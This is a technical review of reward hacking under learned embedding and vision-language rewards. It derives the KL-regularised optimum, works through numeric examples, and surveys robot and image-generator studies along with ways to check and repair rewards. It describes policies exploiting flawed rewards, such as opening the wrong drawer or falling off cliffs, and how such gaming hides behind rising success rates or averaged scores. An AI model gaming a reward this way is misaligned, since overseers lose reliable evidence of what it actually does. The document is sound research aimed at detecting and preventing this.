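If training includes a KL penalty, as it often does when the policy starts from a pretrained model, one can calculate how much a false positive gains. The objective is

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy, π is the trained policy and β is the penalty weight. The KL divergence is

KL(π, π₀) = Σ over rollouts [ π(rollout) × log( π(rollout) / π₀(rollout) ) ]

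which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best policy under this objective for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) does the same for whole rollouts. Writing r for the reward of a rollout, the argument runs as follows:

1. Combine the reward and the penalty in one sum: Σ π × [ r − β × log(π / π₀) ].

2. Since r = β × log(e^(r/β)), this sum equals −β × Σ π × log( π / (π₀ × e^(r/β)) ).

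3. The products π₀ × e^(r/β) don't add up to 1, so divide them by their total, Z. The result is a proper policy, π* = π₀ × e^(r/β) / Z.

4. The objective is now β × log Z − β × KL(π, π*). Z doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which means that π = π*.

The best policy therefore gives each rollout a probability proportional to its probability under the starting policy multiplied by exp(reward/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Errors in the reward carry over to the evidence, so a false positive with a score of 0.75 gets the same boost as a real success with that score.

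Suppose a robot succeeds in 20% of its rollouts before training. Another 15% are lookalike failures, whose embeddings are close to a success, and the remaining 65% are plain failures. With β = 0.5:

| Outcome | Share before | Score | e^(score/0.5) | Share × exponential | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.99 | 35% |
| Lookalike failure | 15% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.67 | 24% |
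| Plain failure | 65% | 0.30 | 1.82 | 1.18 | 42% |

Success scores highest, but lookalike failures also increase by more than half, as both replace plain failures. A researcher who tracked only the success rate would see it rise from 20% to 35% and have little reason to suspect the reward.

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) write the rule as a ratio, in which the odds of one outcome relative to another change by a factor of e^(difference in reward / β). In the example this factor is e^0.1 ≈ 1.11, so successes per lookalike rise only from 1.33 to 1.47. Even an encoder that ranks every outcome correctly may therefore do little to shift the policy from lookalikes to successes.

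### Weak and strong optimisation

A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point. *CriticHack* uses the rule to distinguish weak from strong optimisation. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its mean reward exceeds the mean over all the rollouts it can replace. In the example, that mean is only 0.47 because plain failures are common and score badly, so lookalikes, which score 0.75, become more frequent. As plain failures disappear, the mean rises. Once it passes 0.75, successes start to replace lookalikes.

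The next table repeats the calculation for smaller values of β. In the last two columns, the encoder's error is slightly larger, and it scores lookalikes at 0.85, above real successes.

| β | Success (lookalike scores 0.75) | Lookalike | Success (lookalike scores 0.85) | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 24% | 33% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 32% | 45% | 43% |
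| 0.1 | 68% | 31% | 44% | 55% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 10% | 90% |

With the correct ranking, the lookalikes peak at about a third of all rollouts and then decline, while with the wrong ranking, the success rate more than doubles before collapsing. The two encoders are almost indistinguishable at β = 0.5, so a short or cautious training run is poor evidence of how a long one will turn out.

Under strong optimisation, average scores matter less than the highest ones. Suppose one rollout in a thousand ends in a strange pose that the encoder scores at 1.0. If lookalikes score 0.75, that pose makes up 0.3% of rollouts at β = 0.5, 2.4% at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.02. A test on a few hundred recorded attempts could easily miss the pose.

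β is not the only setting that controls the strength of optimisation. Some training runs periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that training to the optimum against k successive references is equivalent to dividing β by k, so a cautious β of 0.5 with five references leads to the same place as 0.1. In its experiments the learned reward did behave this way. The true reward, however, came out considerably higher with resets than with a small β, which the formula can't explain.

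Keeping β large limits the damage but has drawbacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that staying close to the starting policy limits how much the probability of a hack can change, so that probability stays small only if it was small to begin with. The penalty also doesn't depend on which rollouts are correct, so it holds back successes as well. In the first table, the robot still fails in about two thirds of its rollouts after training. He et al. describe the same problem in image generators, where a strong penalty slows learning and keeps the model close to a mediocre starting point.

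### Where real training departs from the rule

The rule describes the best possible policy, assuming that training can raise or lower the probability of each rollout separately. In practice, training takes small steps on a network whose parameters affect every rollout at once. An agent that learns from scratch also usually has no penalty for moving away from its starting policy, so its situation is closer to β = 0.

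Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured the difference in a system small enough for them to calculate every probability exactly. A tiny language model answered 64 multiplication problems, and a checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each. Since both earn the same reward, under the rule their ratio within each problem should never change. Before training, 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong.

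When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training reduced this figure to 2.5%. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the figure ended at 16.0% on average, with runs ranging from 2% to 56%. At three times the learning rate, it rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. This happened because the problems shared parameters, so that rewarding a wrong answer on one problem made it more likely on the others, while giving it no reward made it less likely. The pattern disappeared when each problem had its own parameters.

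The reward in this experiment was an exact checker with a deliberate flaw, so the percentages aren't evidence about encoders. But an encoder's blind spots probably resemble the second case. If an encoder can't distinguish a full cup from an empty one, it will fail wherever the cup stands, and the same trick will earn a reward in nearly every rollout.

### VIP's test with stronger planners

Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates exploits a reward in much the same way, without any training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that if agreement with a user's false beliefs is overrepresented among a language model's highest-scoring outputs, choosing from more candidates makes such agreement more common.

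In the robot example, the highest-scoring of 32 rollouts is a success 99.9% of the time if lookalikes score 0.75. If they score 0.85, a random rollout succeeds 20% of the time, the highest-scoring of four succeeds 34% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 32 succeeds less than 1% of the time. Increasing the number of candidates is therefore an easy way to test whether a reward still identifies successes when selection is stronger.

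Ma and colleagues ran this kind of test on VIP in their simulated kitchen by having the planner consider more than its usual 32 candidates. The success rate rose steadily from about 30% to as much as 44% with VIP's rewards, but it often fell with rewards from the strongest competing encoders, R3M and a network trained on ImageNet.

This is clearer evidence about the rewards than most training runs provide. The planner tried candidate movements in the simulator itself and used the encoder only to score them, so a policy misreading its camera can't explain a poor result. The researchers also measured how far the robot and the object were from their true goal positions. VIP's reward reduced both distances fairly reliably across tasks and camera views. With several of the other encoders, the robot on average ended up further from its goal position than it started, even though the planner chose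 movements to minimize embedding distance.

The planner looks only a short way ahead, so in some of the failures it may have got stuck where the embedding distance to the goal had to rise before it could fall. Even with VIP's reward, the planner left more than half the tasks unsolved.

### False positives and BiMI

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that compare an agent's recent behaviour with a written instruction. They used CLIP and X-CLIP, a version for video, fine-tuned on expert play in three games: Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter and a long navigation task in the grid world Minigrid. They added the similarity reward to each game's own sparse reward.

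One study first tested the encoders on pairs of recordings and instructions that no longer matched. The mismatches were made by playing recordings backwards, putting "do not" in front of instructions, swapping the order of two subtasks or removing one of them. The altered pairs still scored highly. During training, agents in Montezuma's Revenge received rewards across large areas of the screen, even for falling off cliffs.

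To find out which kind of error does more harm, the researchers built two artificial rewards with known faults. One sometimes failed to reward a subgoal the agent had reached. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a small, one-time bonus of 0.1 at certain wrong locations. The false positives reduced the final score more, plausibly because an agent that misses one reward can still follow the others, while a false reward draws it to a location that doesn't help. However, removing the reward for a given percentage of subgoals isn't obviously comparable with adding bonuses to the same percentage of the map.

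The researchers also give a theoretical argument that treats the similarity as an estimate of future reward. Overestimates loosen a known limit on the policy's shortfall while underestimates don't, though a looser limit doesn't prove that the policy will be worse. They acknowledge that their very sparse games may exaggerate the harm from false positives, and that rewarding a partly correct attempt can sometimes help exploration.

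Their remedy, BiMI, pays

r = max(0, 1 − f) the first time the similarity reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise

where f is how often the previous policy's behaviour passed the threshold for that instruction. If "climb the ladder" passes in 2% of time steps, fulfilling it earns 0.98. If it passes in 60% of them, the signal is probably unreliable and earns only 0.40. The threshold comes from recordings of correct behaviour, and the researchers set it so that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, would pass.

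The table shows scores for the single-image version of the reward. The novelty bonus comes from DEIR, a separate method that rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and uses no instructions.

| Added to the game's own reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
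| Similarity and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Agents trained with the plain similarity reward did worse than agents with no extra reward in all three games. BiMI tripled the plain reward's score in Minigrid, but this is weaker evidence for BiMI than it seems, since the novelty bonus alone did almost as well there as the two combined. In Montezuma's Revenge, the combination gave by far the best result. In Crafter, BiMI lowered the score further, and every agent with a similarity reward scored well below one with no extra reward.

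BiMI sets its threshold using recordings of correct behaviour, which determine how many successes pass but don't limit how many failures do. A failure that resembles success will also pass if it scores as high as an ordinary success. Discounting frequent signals helps only after the policy has begun to exploit them.

The YouTube agents of Aytar and colleagues, which did very well in Montezuma's Revenge, were also rewarded using a similarity threshold. But they had to collect their checkpoints roughly in order, so they would have earned no reward for falling off a cliff far from the next checkpoint.

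### MARVL

In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that BiMI has not effectively solved the false-positive problem. They did not include BiMI in their comparisons, so the mixed results from Huang and colleagues are better evidence for this claim than anything in *MARVL*. Their diagnosis of the encoder is more useful. They used CLIP to embed images of five simulated manipulation tasks from three camera positions, and the embeddings clustered by camera position instead of by task. In a recording of a robot pressing a button correctly, the similarity between the images and the instruction rose and fell with little relation to progress.

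They changed the reward in several ways. They fine-tuned the encoder on 500 images to separate the scene from the viewpoint in its output, and kept only the scene part. They also split each task into stages and shrank the part of any change in the embedding that does not point from the stage's starting image to its goal image. Suppose progress moves the embedding along the first of two coordinates and a change of lighting moves it along the second. If the embedding has shifted by (0.5, 2), shrinking the second coordinate by 90% leaves (0.5, 0.2), so progress now changes the embedding more than lighting does.

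Finally, they suppressed low scores with a soft threshold taken from the agent's first 10,000 steps. This is nearly the opposite of BiMI's threshold, because an untrained agent fails almost all the time. Their threshold filters out scores from aimless movement, but a lookalike that the agent only discovers later can still exceed it.

On eight tasks, MARVL's reward led to higher success rates than the rewards from LIV and two other methods. On some tasks it matched or beat a hand-written reward. Without the threshold, performance on the button task collapsed during training. All these agents also received a true success signal, so Zhou and colleagues show that a cleaner similarity gives better guidance, but they don't show that it could safely define the task by itself.

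### Image generators

An image generator can produce almost any arrangement of pixels, so it has far more ways to exploit an encoder than a robot arm does. Hong, Kao and colleagues trained an image generator on several rewards in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026). The closest of these to an embedding reward is HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences between images. It scores an image against its written prompt rather than a demonstration.

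With HPS as the only reward, HPS and a separate measure of aesthetic quality rose, while two measures of whether the image contained the right things fell. The images became vivid and over-saturated, with distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and objects that merged into each other. After about 1,200 of a planned 3,000 steps, the measurements began to collapse.

The researchers then tested whether HPS could detect such flaws, using 202 pairs of images that each had one sound and one visibly flawed image for the same prompt. HPS scored the sound image higher in 108 pairs, or 53%, barely better than chance. An older aesthetic score that also uses CLIP's embeddings did so in only 84 pairs, so it tended to favour the flawed images. Rewards like these give the generator little or no reward for drawing limbs correctly.

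Yet the generator trained on HPS scored higher than the original on WISE, a separate benchmark, rising from 0.24 to 0.30 for matching the prompt and from 0.36 to 0.45 for realism. When Hong and colleagues added a second reward that penalises visible flaws, realism reached 0.58. This resembles the robot example, where training improves the average result while a particular kind of failure becomes more common. *CriticHack* also found this problem in robots, with reward models that scored opening the wrong drawer almost as highly as opening the right one.

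### Training without visible hacking

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence on the other side in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*. They trained agents from scratch using only rewards from an unmodified CLIP model. In a simulated house, the agents had to find objects, lift them or put them next to other objects. On an emulated Android phone, they had to open particular apps.

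The true reward, which the agents never received, rose along with the CLIP reward in every group of tasks, and the researchers saw no reward hacking within their training budget. As the encoders increased in size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they classified recorded attempts more accurately, and agents trained on their rewards did better at the real tasks.

The form of their reward probably contributed. Instead of using the similarity directly, they compared it with the similarities to other goals:

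p = e^(similarity to the goal / τ) / Σ over all listed goals [ e^(similarity to that goal / τ) ]

where τ sets how sharply p responds to differences. The agent received 1 if p exceeded a threshold, and the episode then ended. Suppose an agent has to hold a red ball, and the list also contains a blue one. With the red ball in its hand, the similarities are 0.28 for red and 0.26 for blue. With the blue ball, they are the other way round. A fixed threshold of 0.25 would reward both. With τ = 0.01, however, p is 0.88 for the right ball and 0.12 for the wrong one. The comparison handles mistakes that match another goal on the list, though not a failure that resembles none of them. Ending the episode also prevents the agent from collecting the reward again by lingering.

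But Baumli and colleagues count reward hacking only when the true reward drops while the learned reward keeps rising. In the robot example with lookalikes at 0.75, success rises at every step, so that training run would not count as reward hacking, even with lookalikes in nearly a third of its rollouts. Baumli and colleagues did find a systematic gap between the two rewards, which shows that the CLIP reward made mistakes throughout, but not whether particular failures were becoming more common.

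### Why the results differ

Strength of optimisation explains part of the difference. HPS looked like a reasonable reward for several hundred steps, and R3M was a tolerable guide for a planner with few candidates. The agents in the house and on the phone might also have run into trouble with ten times the training, but the first part of a learning curve is not enough to tell.

Encoder quality also matters, but general quality is a weak guide to how well the reward will work. HPS, the rewards in Huang and colleagues' games and the successful rewards for phone apps all come from the CLIP family. A stronger planner had opposite effects on R3M and VIP, despite their similarities. The encoder needs to separate success from the particular failures that the policy is likely to produce. Larger encoders seem to do this better, at least on tasks like those of Baumli and colleagues.

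Whether a policy exploits an embedding reward often depends mainly on whether it can easily reach a failure that looks like success. When the task is to open Gmail, a screen that looks like Gmail almost always means success, and it is hard to imagine a failure that the encoder would score highly. But falling off a cliff in Montezuma's Revenge takes no skill, so the agent is bound to discover that it earns reward. Shapira and colleagues give an exact form of this dependence for the reweighting rule, under which the change in a behaviour's share is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is its share before training. A behaviour that never occurs therefore can't grow. Real training can discover new behaviour, so this result is only a guide there.

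The starting policy therefore makes a large difference even with the same reward. With the original scores and β = 0.5, if the robot begins with 1% successes and 60% lookalikes, training raises lookalikes to 78% and successes only to 1.4%. If it begins with 90% successes and 5% of each kind of failure, the average reward is 0.77, which is above the lookalikes' score, so lookalikes become rarer from the start. This alone makes it worthwhile to imitate some demonstrations before reinforcement learning.

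It is less clear whether more capable policies exploit rewards more. Wang and colleagues expect that they do, because they search more effectively. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in models that answer questions about images, although its rewards used answer formats and keywords instead of embeddings. With the crudest reward, a judge model classed 42.6% of answers from a 2-billion-parameter policy as reward hacking, compared with 18.3% from a 32-billion-parameter policy. However, the judge rated more than half of the larger policy's answers worse than those from before reinforcement learning. A larger policy can probably find more ways to do the task and more ways to exploit the reward, and the reward determines which of them training favours.

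## Testing a reward and repairing it

Before training a policy on a learned reward, developers usually check whether the reward scores recorded successes above recorded failures. During training, they check whether task success increases. Some evidence supports both checks. Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks using versions of a reward model from different stages of its training. Versions with smaller scoring errors on held-out attempts tended to produce better policies (a correlation of 0.83). In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, a general vision-language model judged whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut in place. The reward rose during training although the robot never completed the task, a problem that measuring task success would have revealed.

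*CriticHack*, published in October 2026, reports robots that passed both checks while a harmful behaviour became much more common.

### The wrong drawer

In the main experiment, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. A rollout counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The starting policy, which had learned by imitation, succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

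The researchers trained this policy separately with each of several rewards, keeping the task, starting point and algorithm the same. Robometer and RoboReward are the reward models described earlier, and true completion is how far the middle drawer opened, as measured by the simulator. The table shows the changes in percentage points, measured over 512 test rollouts per policy.

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
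|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and by no more than 4.1 points in any of the five runs with true completion, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A developer who measured only success would have seen the success rate rise from about 17% to 27% and missed the increase in these failures.

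These figures understate the harm because they leave out rollouts in which the robot opened both drawers. Over a larger set of eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that increase came from rollouts that also opened the upper drawer.

The researchers then ran the policies on a physical arm, without further training, for 120 trials per condition.

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
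|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained groups differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures (95% interval roughly 4 to 25), so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

### What an average score hides

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups, such as successes and failures. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score that separates the groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5.

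On the starting policy's 512 rollouts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good. But the 424 failures were of two kinds. In 352 of them the robot achieved little, and Robometer separated these from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. In the other 72 the robot opened the wrong drawer, and here the AUROC was only 0.539. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures:

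(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 ≈ 0.850

Wrong-object failures hardly affect the average because they make up only 17% of the total. Robometer did even worse in a second drawer experiment, which began from a different policy. Its AUROC over all the rollouts collected there was 0.813, but its AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures was 0.372, so it usually scored wrong-drawer rollouts higher than successes.

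The researchers looked for the cause by scoring the same videos with other instructions. With "pick up the cup", every kind of video averaged below 0.02. With "open the top drawer", videos of the robot opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while videos of it opening the top drawer averaged only 0.60. Robometer's score evidently depends much more on the kind of action than on which drawer the instruction names.

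A reward that ranks attempts less accurately can also train better policies. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, by Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, compares several rewards for the simulated sweeping task. XIRL trained on a mixture of good and bad videos had a Kendall's tau of 0.61 on recorded attempts. The version that first grouped the videos by quality had a tau of 0.52 but produced far better policies. This need not contradict the correlation that Lee and colleagues found. They compared versions of one model, and most kinds of error probably shrank together as it trained. Ranking accuracy is a weaker guide to policy quality when comparing different kinds of reward.

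### A check before training

By the exponential reweighting rule, a failure tends to become more common if it outscores the rollouts it can replace, even when successes score higher still. In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, but the mean over all rollouts was only 0.32. *CriticHack* turns this into a procedure, given here with some practical additions:

1. Run the starting policy a few hundred times in the situations planned for testing. The researchers used 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

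2. Sort the rollouts by what really happened, using the simulator's state or by watching the videos. Separate the failures by kind, such as acting on the wrong object, stopping just short, or skipping a step. The highest-scoring failures are a good place to look for categories.

3. Score every rollout with the exact reward planned for training, including any thresholds and bonuses, and add up the total for each.

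4. For each kind of failure, decide which outcomes it can replace and compare its mean score with theirs. If the failure scores higher, expect training to make it more common, and repair the reward first.

5. If no failure scores higher, start training and continue to measure every outcome.

The fourth step takes the most judgement. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace almost any rollout, so the right comparison was with the overall mean. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or almost the same red. The starting policy chose between the cubes mostly by position. In one scene with the near-red decoy, 74% of its stacks used the cube in the first position, and 78% did after the researchers swapped the cubes. Stacking the decoy therefore replaced stacking the target, so the right comparison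 was with the score of a success.

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube the robot used. The researchers therefore predicted that training would increase wrong stacks if the near-red decoy was in that position, but not if the two cubes swapped places. They also predicted no increase when training mixed near-red and blue decoys, because Robometer scored blue stacks very low.

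| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Score to beat | Prediction | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 14% → 26% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
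| Stacking, mixed decoys in second position | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

The researchers made the prediction in the first row after training and the others before. Comparing with the overall mean, which was about 0.3 in all three stacking set-ups, would have raised false alarms in the last two rows. The check's prediction was right in all nine experiments where the researchers applied it, including two with a repaired reward. That is a strong record for a test that takes little effort, although it covers only two tasks and one kind of failure.

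The check also works on real video. When the researchers scored recordings of the starting policy on the physical arm, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 over all trials.

The check has two important gaps. First, under strong optimisation the highest scores matter more than the mean, so the highest-scoring rollouts are worth inspecting too. In the second drawer experiment, 13 of the top 16 were wrong-object failures. Second, the check can miss behaviour that the starting policy rarely or never produces. If a failure doesn't appear in 512 rollouts, its true frequency could still be as high as about 0.6%, and training can also create new behaviour.

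### The same test on an embedding reward

*CriticHack* includes one embedding reward, LIV, which here measured the similarity between the last camera image and the instruction. The policy generates movements from random noise, and in the more restricted set-up used to test LIV, training could change only how often the policy used each of 24 fixed noise patterns. The table combines four runs of the stacking task with the blue decoy.

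| | Stacks the target | Stacks the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32% | 28% |
| Trained on LIV | 6% | 69% |
| Trained on true success | 88% | 7% |

Success fell in these runs, so the usual check during training would have revealed the problem. Training on LIV raised the average cosine similarity only slightly, from about −0.170 to −0.163, and training on true success lowered it slightly, to about −0.177. A policy that had become good at the task therefore scored worse on LIV than the policy it started from.

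Training on LIV did not reliably increase wrong stacks in any of the four runs with the near-red decoy, or wrong-object failures in any of six drawer runs. But success did not reliably rise in any of these runs either. A reward that teaches the policy nothing can look safe, so an absence of hacking is reassuring only if the policy is also improving. LIV failed with the blue cube, which a person would find easier to tell from the red one, so what looks similar to a human is an unreliable guide to a reward's weak points.

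*CriticHack* did not test rewards based on the distance between camera images and a demonstration. Its percentages don't carry over to these embedding distances, and nothing in its results suggests that they are safer. They might avoid Robometer's particular mistake, because a goal image shows which drawer should be open and no instruction needs interpreting. However, an image with the wrong drawer open differs from the goal image in only part of the picture, and plain encoders, unlike Robometer and RoboReward, aren't trained on failures. The procedure needs only a score for each rollout, so it applies to embedding distances without changes.

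### What to monitor during training

The most useful record is how often each outcome occurs, measured at regular intervals on the same test situations. It should include unwanted side effects within successful rollouts, such as opening both drawers. Fixed situations also make it possible to follow individual cases. In the second drawer experiment, the researchers compared 2,560 pairs of rollouts before and after training on Robometer. In 302 pairs a plain failure had become a success, and in 189 a plain failure had become a wrong-object failure. Only 45 successes had become wrong-object failures. The success rate alone would not show that successes and wrong-object failures were both replacing plain failures.

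The score comparison is also worth repeating at each checkpoint, because the mean score rises as plain failures disappear, and the policy may have found new behaviour. If a simulator can measure true success, a short training run on that signal gives a baseline. Without the completion runs, one could have blamed the task or the algorithm for the wrong drawers. Watching the highest-scoring rollouts takes little effort and doesn't require knowing in advance what to look for.

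### Putting the other objects back

When the check flags a reward, one repair is to remove whatever gives the failure its score. In a wrong-object failure, the score comes from the robot moving an object that the instruction doesn't name. *CriticHack* therefore changes the frames before scoring them. For each of the eight frames that Robometer receives, the simulator restores the scene at that moment, returns every unnamed object to its starting position, and renders the frame again. The robot and the named objects stay where they were in the original frame. In a wrong-drawer rollout, the new frames show the arm moving while the upper drawer stays still.

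On the starting policy's drawer rollouts, this lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. The mean score of successes fell only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61. After training on the new reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as after training on true completion. In the stacking set-up where Robometer had raised wrong stacks to 69%, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained on the new reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

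In one control experiment, rendering the pictures again without moving anything back did not help, so the reset itself made the difference. Another control used a simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. The starting policy had nudged another drawer by at least 1 mm in 85 of its 88 successes, and training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25.

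The repair needs no labelled outcomes or changes to the reward model, but it needs a list of the objects that matter and a simulator that can restore past states. It can't be applied directly to recordings from a real robot, although policies trained with it in simulation can run on one. It also doesn't help with failures that involve the right object, such as a plug held just outside its socket.

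### Realigning the embedding with human preferences

Some failures come from an embedding that responds to the wrong features. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, adjust the encoder with human comparisons of videos. Each query contains three videos, ranked by preference. Training treats the most preferred, i, as an anchor and brings the next, j, closer to it than the least preferred, k, by maximising

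P = e^(−d(i, j)) / [ e^(−d(i, j)) + e^(−d(i, k)) ]

where d is the optimal transport distance between two videos. If d is 0.5 for the better video and 1.5 for the worse one, P is 0.73. After this training, the encoder stays fixed, and the reward is the optimal transport reward described earlier, computed against preferred demonstrations.

The researchers tested the method on tasks that require reaching the goal in a particular way. In one, a simulated arm had to push two objects to a target area together instead of one at a time. With 150 queries, the policy succeeded about 70% of the time, close to the result with the true reward. With 25 queries, it succeeded about 45% of the time. Optimal transport with other encoders, including R3M and one trained on cycle-consistency, reached about 10% at most. A reward model trained directly on the same 150 queries also failed, apparently because its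 scores depended on irrelevant parts of the image.

The second study, by Mattson and colleagues, got less encouraging results with similar triplets on the sweeping task. It used mixed-quality videos of several bodies, and straight-line distance instead of optimal transport. The resulting policies did about as badly as those trained with a simple classifier of goal images. A reward model trained directly on 5,000 pairwise preferences did much better. So did the version of XIRL that sorts videos by quality, which needed only about 600 ratings.

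The two studies differ in their data, their distance measure and the number of labels, so they don't establish when realignment works. Training a reward model directly probably needs thousands of comparisons, and realignment is more promising with a hundred or so. In both studies, a program that knew the true reward supplied the preferences, and real people are less consistent. Neither study used a physical robot. Realignment can correct only mistakes that appear in the compared videos. To keep a robot from opening the wrong drawer, the queries would have to include rollouts in which it does so.

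### Changing the description of the goal

If the goal is a sentence, changing the text is cheaper than retraining an encoder. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, use a second sentence to describe the scene in its ordinary state. For a simulated humanoid, the goal might be "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the baseline "a humanoid robot". With s, g and b as the CLIP embeddings of the image, goal and baseline, each scaled to length 1, the reward is

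R = 1 − ½ × ‖α × p + (1 − α) × s − g‖²

where p is the point closest to s on the straight line through b and g. With α = 0 this is ordinary cosine similarity. With α = 1, only movement along the line from baseline to goal counts.

Suppose the goal embedding is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the baseline embedding is (−0.6, 0.8, 0), which differ only in the first coordinate. A robot that is nearly kneeling in odd lighting has the embedding (0.5, 0.3, 0.81), and one standing in normal lighting has (0, 0.8, 0.6). The cosine with the goal is 0.54 for the nearly kneeling robot and 0.64 for the standing one, so the standing robot scores higher. With α = 1, the order reverses, with rewards of 0.995 for the nearly kneeling robot and 0.82 for the standing one.

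For the kneeling task, an intermediate α made the reward agree better with human labels of the images, especially with smaller CLIP models. It also made the reward smoother in a simulated task where a car has to climb a hill, after the researchers added realistic textures. But the humanoid already learned to kneel in 100% of trials without the baseline, so there is little evidence that the baseline improves behaviour. The humanoid never managed to stand with its arms crossed. The researchers suspect that CLIP can't distinguish this pose from ordinary standing. If so, no baseline sentence can help, because projection can only remove information from an embedding.

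Subtracting the score for a likely mistake can make a reward worse. *CriticHack* subtracted Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for the correct instruction, "open the middle drawer". Robometer scored successes even higher under the top-drawer instruction than under the correct one, so the subtraction penalised successes. On the rollouts tested, the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures fell from 0.58 to 0.19.

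*From Demonstrations to Rewards* leaves the scoring model unchanged and rewrites the instruction automatically. It cuts 3 to 10 demonstrations into clips that end at different moments, labelled by whether the task is finished. A second model proposes new instructions, and the system keeps one if it improves

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

The small weight puts nearly all the emphasis on false positives, so a useless instruction can outscore a good one. An instruction that rejects 95% of unfinished clips and accepts 90% of finished ones scores 0.959, while one that rejects everything scores 1.00. The researchers therefore repeat the search from several starting points and choose the best result. The new instructions improved policies in simulation and worked for a physical robot putting a lid on a pot. But every clip comes from a successful demonstration,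 so the search mainly prevents the reward from arriving too early. It has no examples of a robot opening the wrong drawer or using the wrong object.

### Retraining on the policy's own failures

A more general repair is to train the reward on the failures that the policy produces. According to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), a policy will exploit a success classifier unless the classifier's negative examples cover all possible states. Nobody can collect such a set in advance, so in the paper's method a person labels a modest number of states during training.

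*CriticHack* shows how effective honest labels can be. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on 384 drawer rollouts, labelled by the simulator. Some came from policies that had already trained on learned rewards, so the set included cases of exploitation. The input was a summary of the embeddings from the policy's own cameras. From the second starting policy, the three rewards led to the following changes in percentage points:

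| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Classifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × classifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Robometer added nothing measurable to the classifier. The embeddings evidently contained enough information to tell the drawers apart, though a large reward model had failed to do so. This suggests that training a linear classifier on a few hundred labels may improve an embedding reward more than changing the distance formula. However, the classifier is specific to one task, and the version for stacking with the blue decoy used 2,536 labels.

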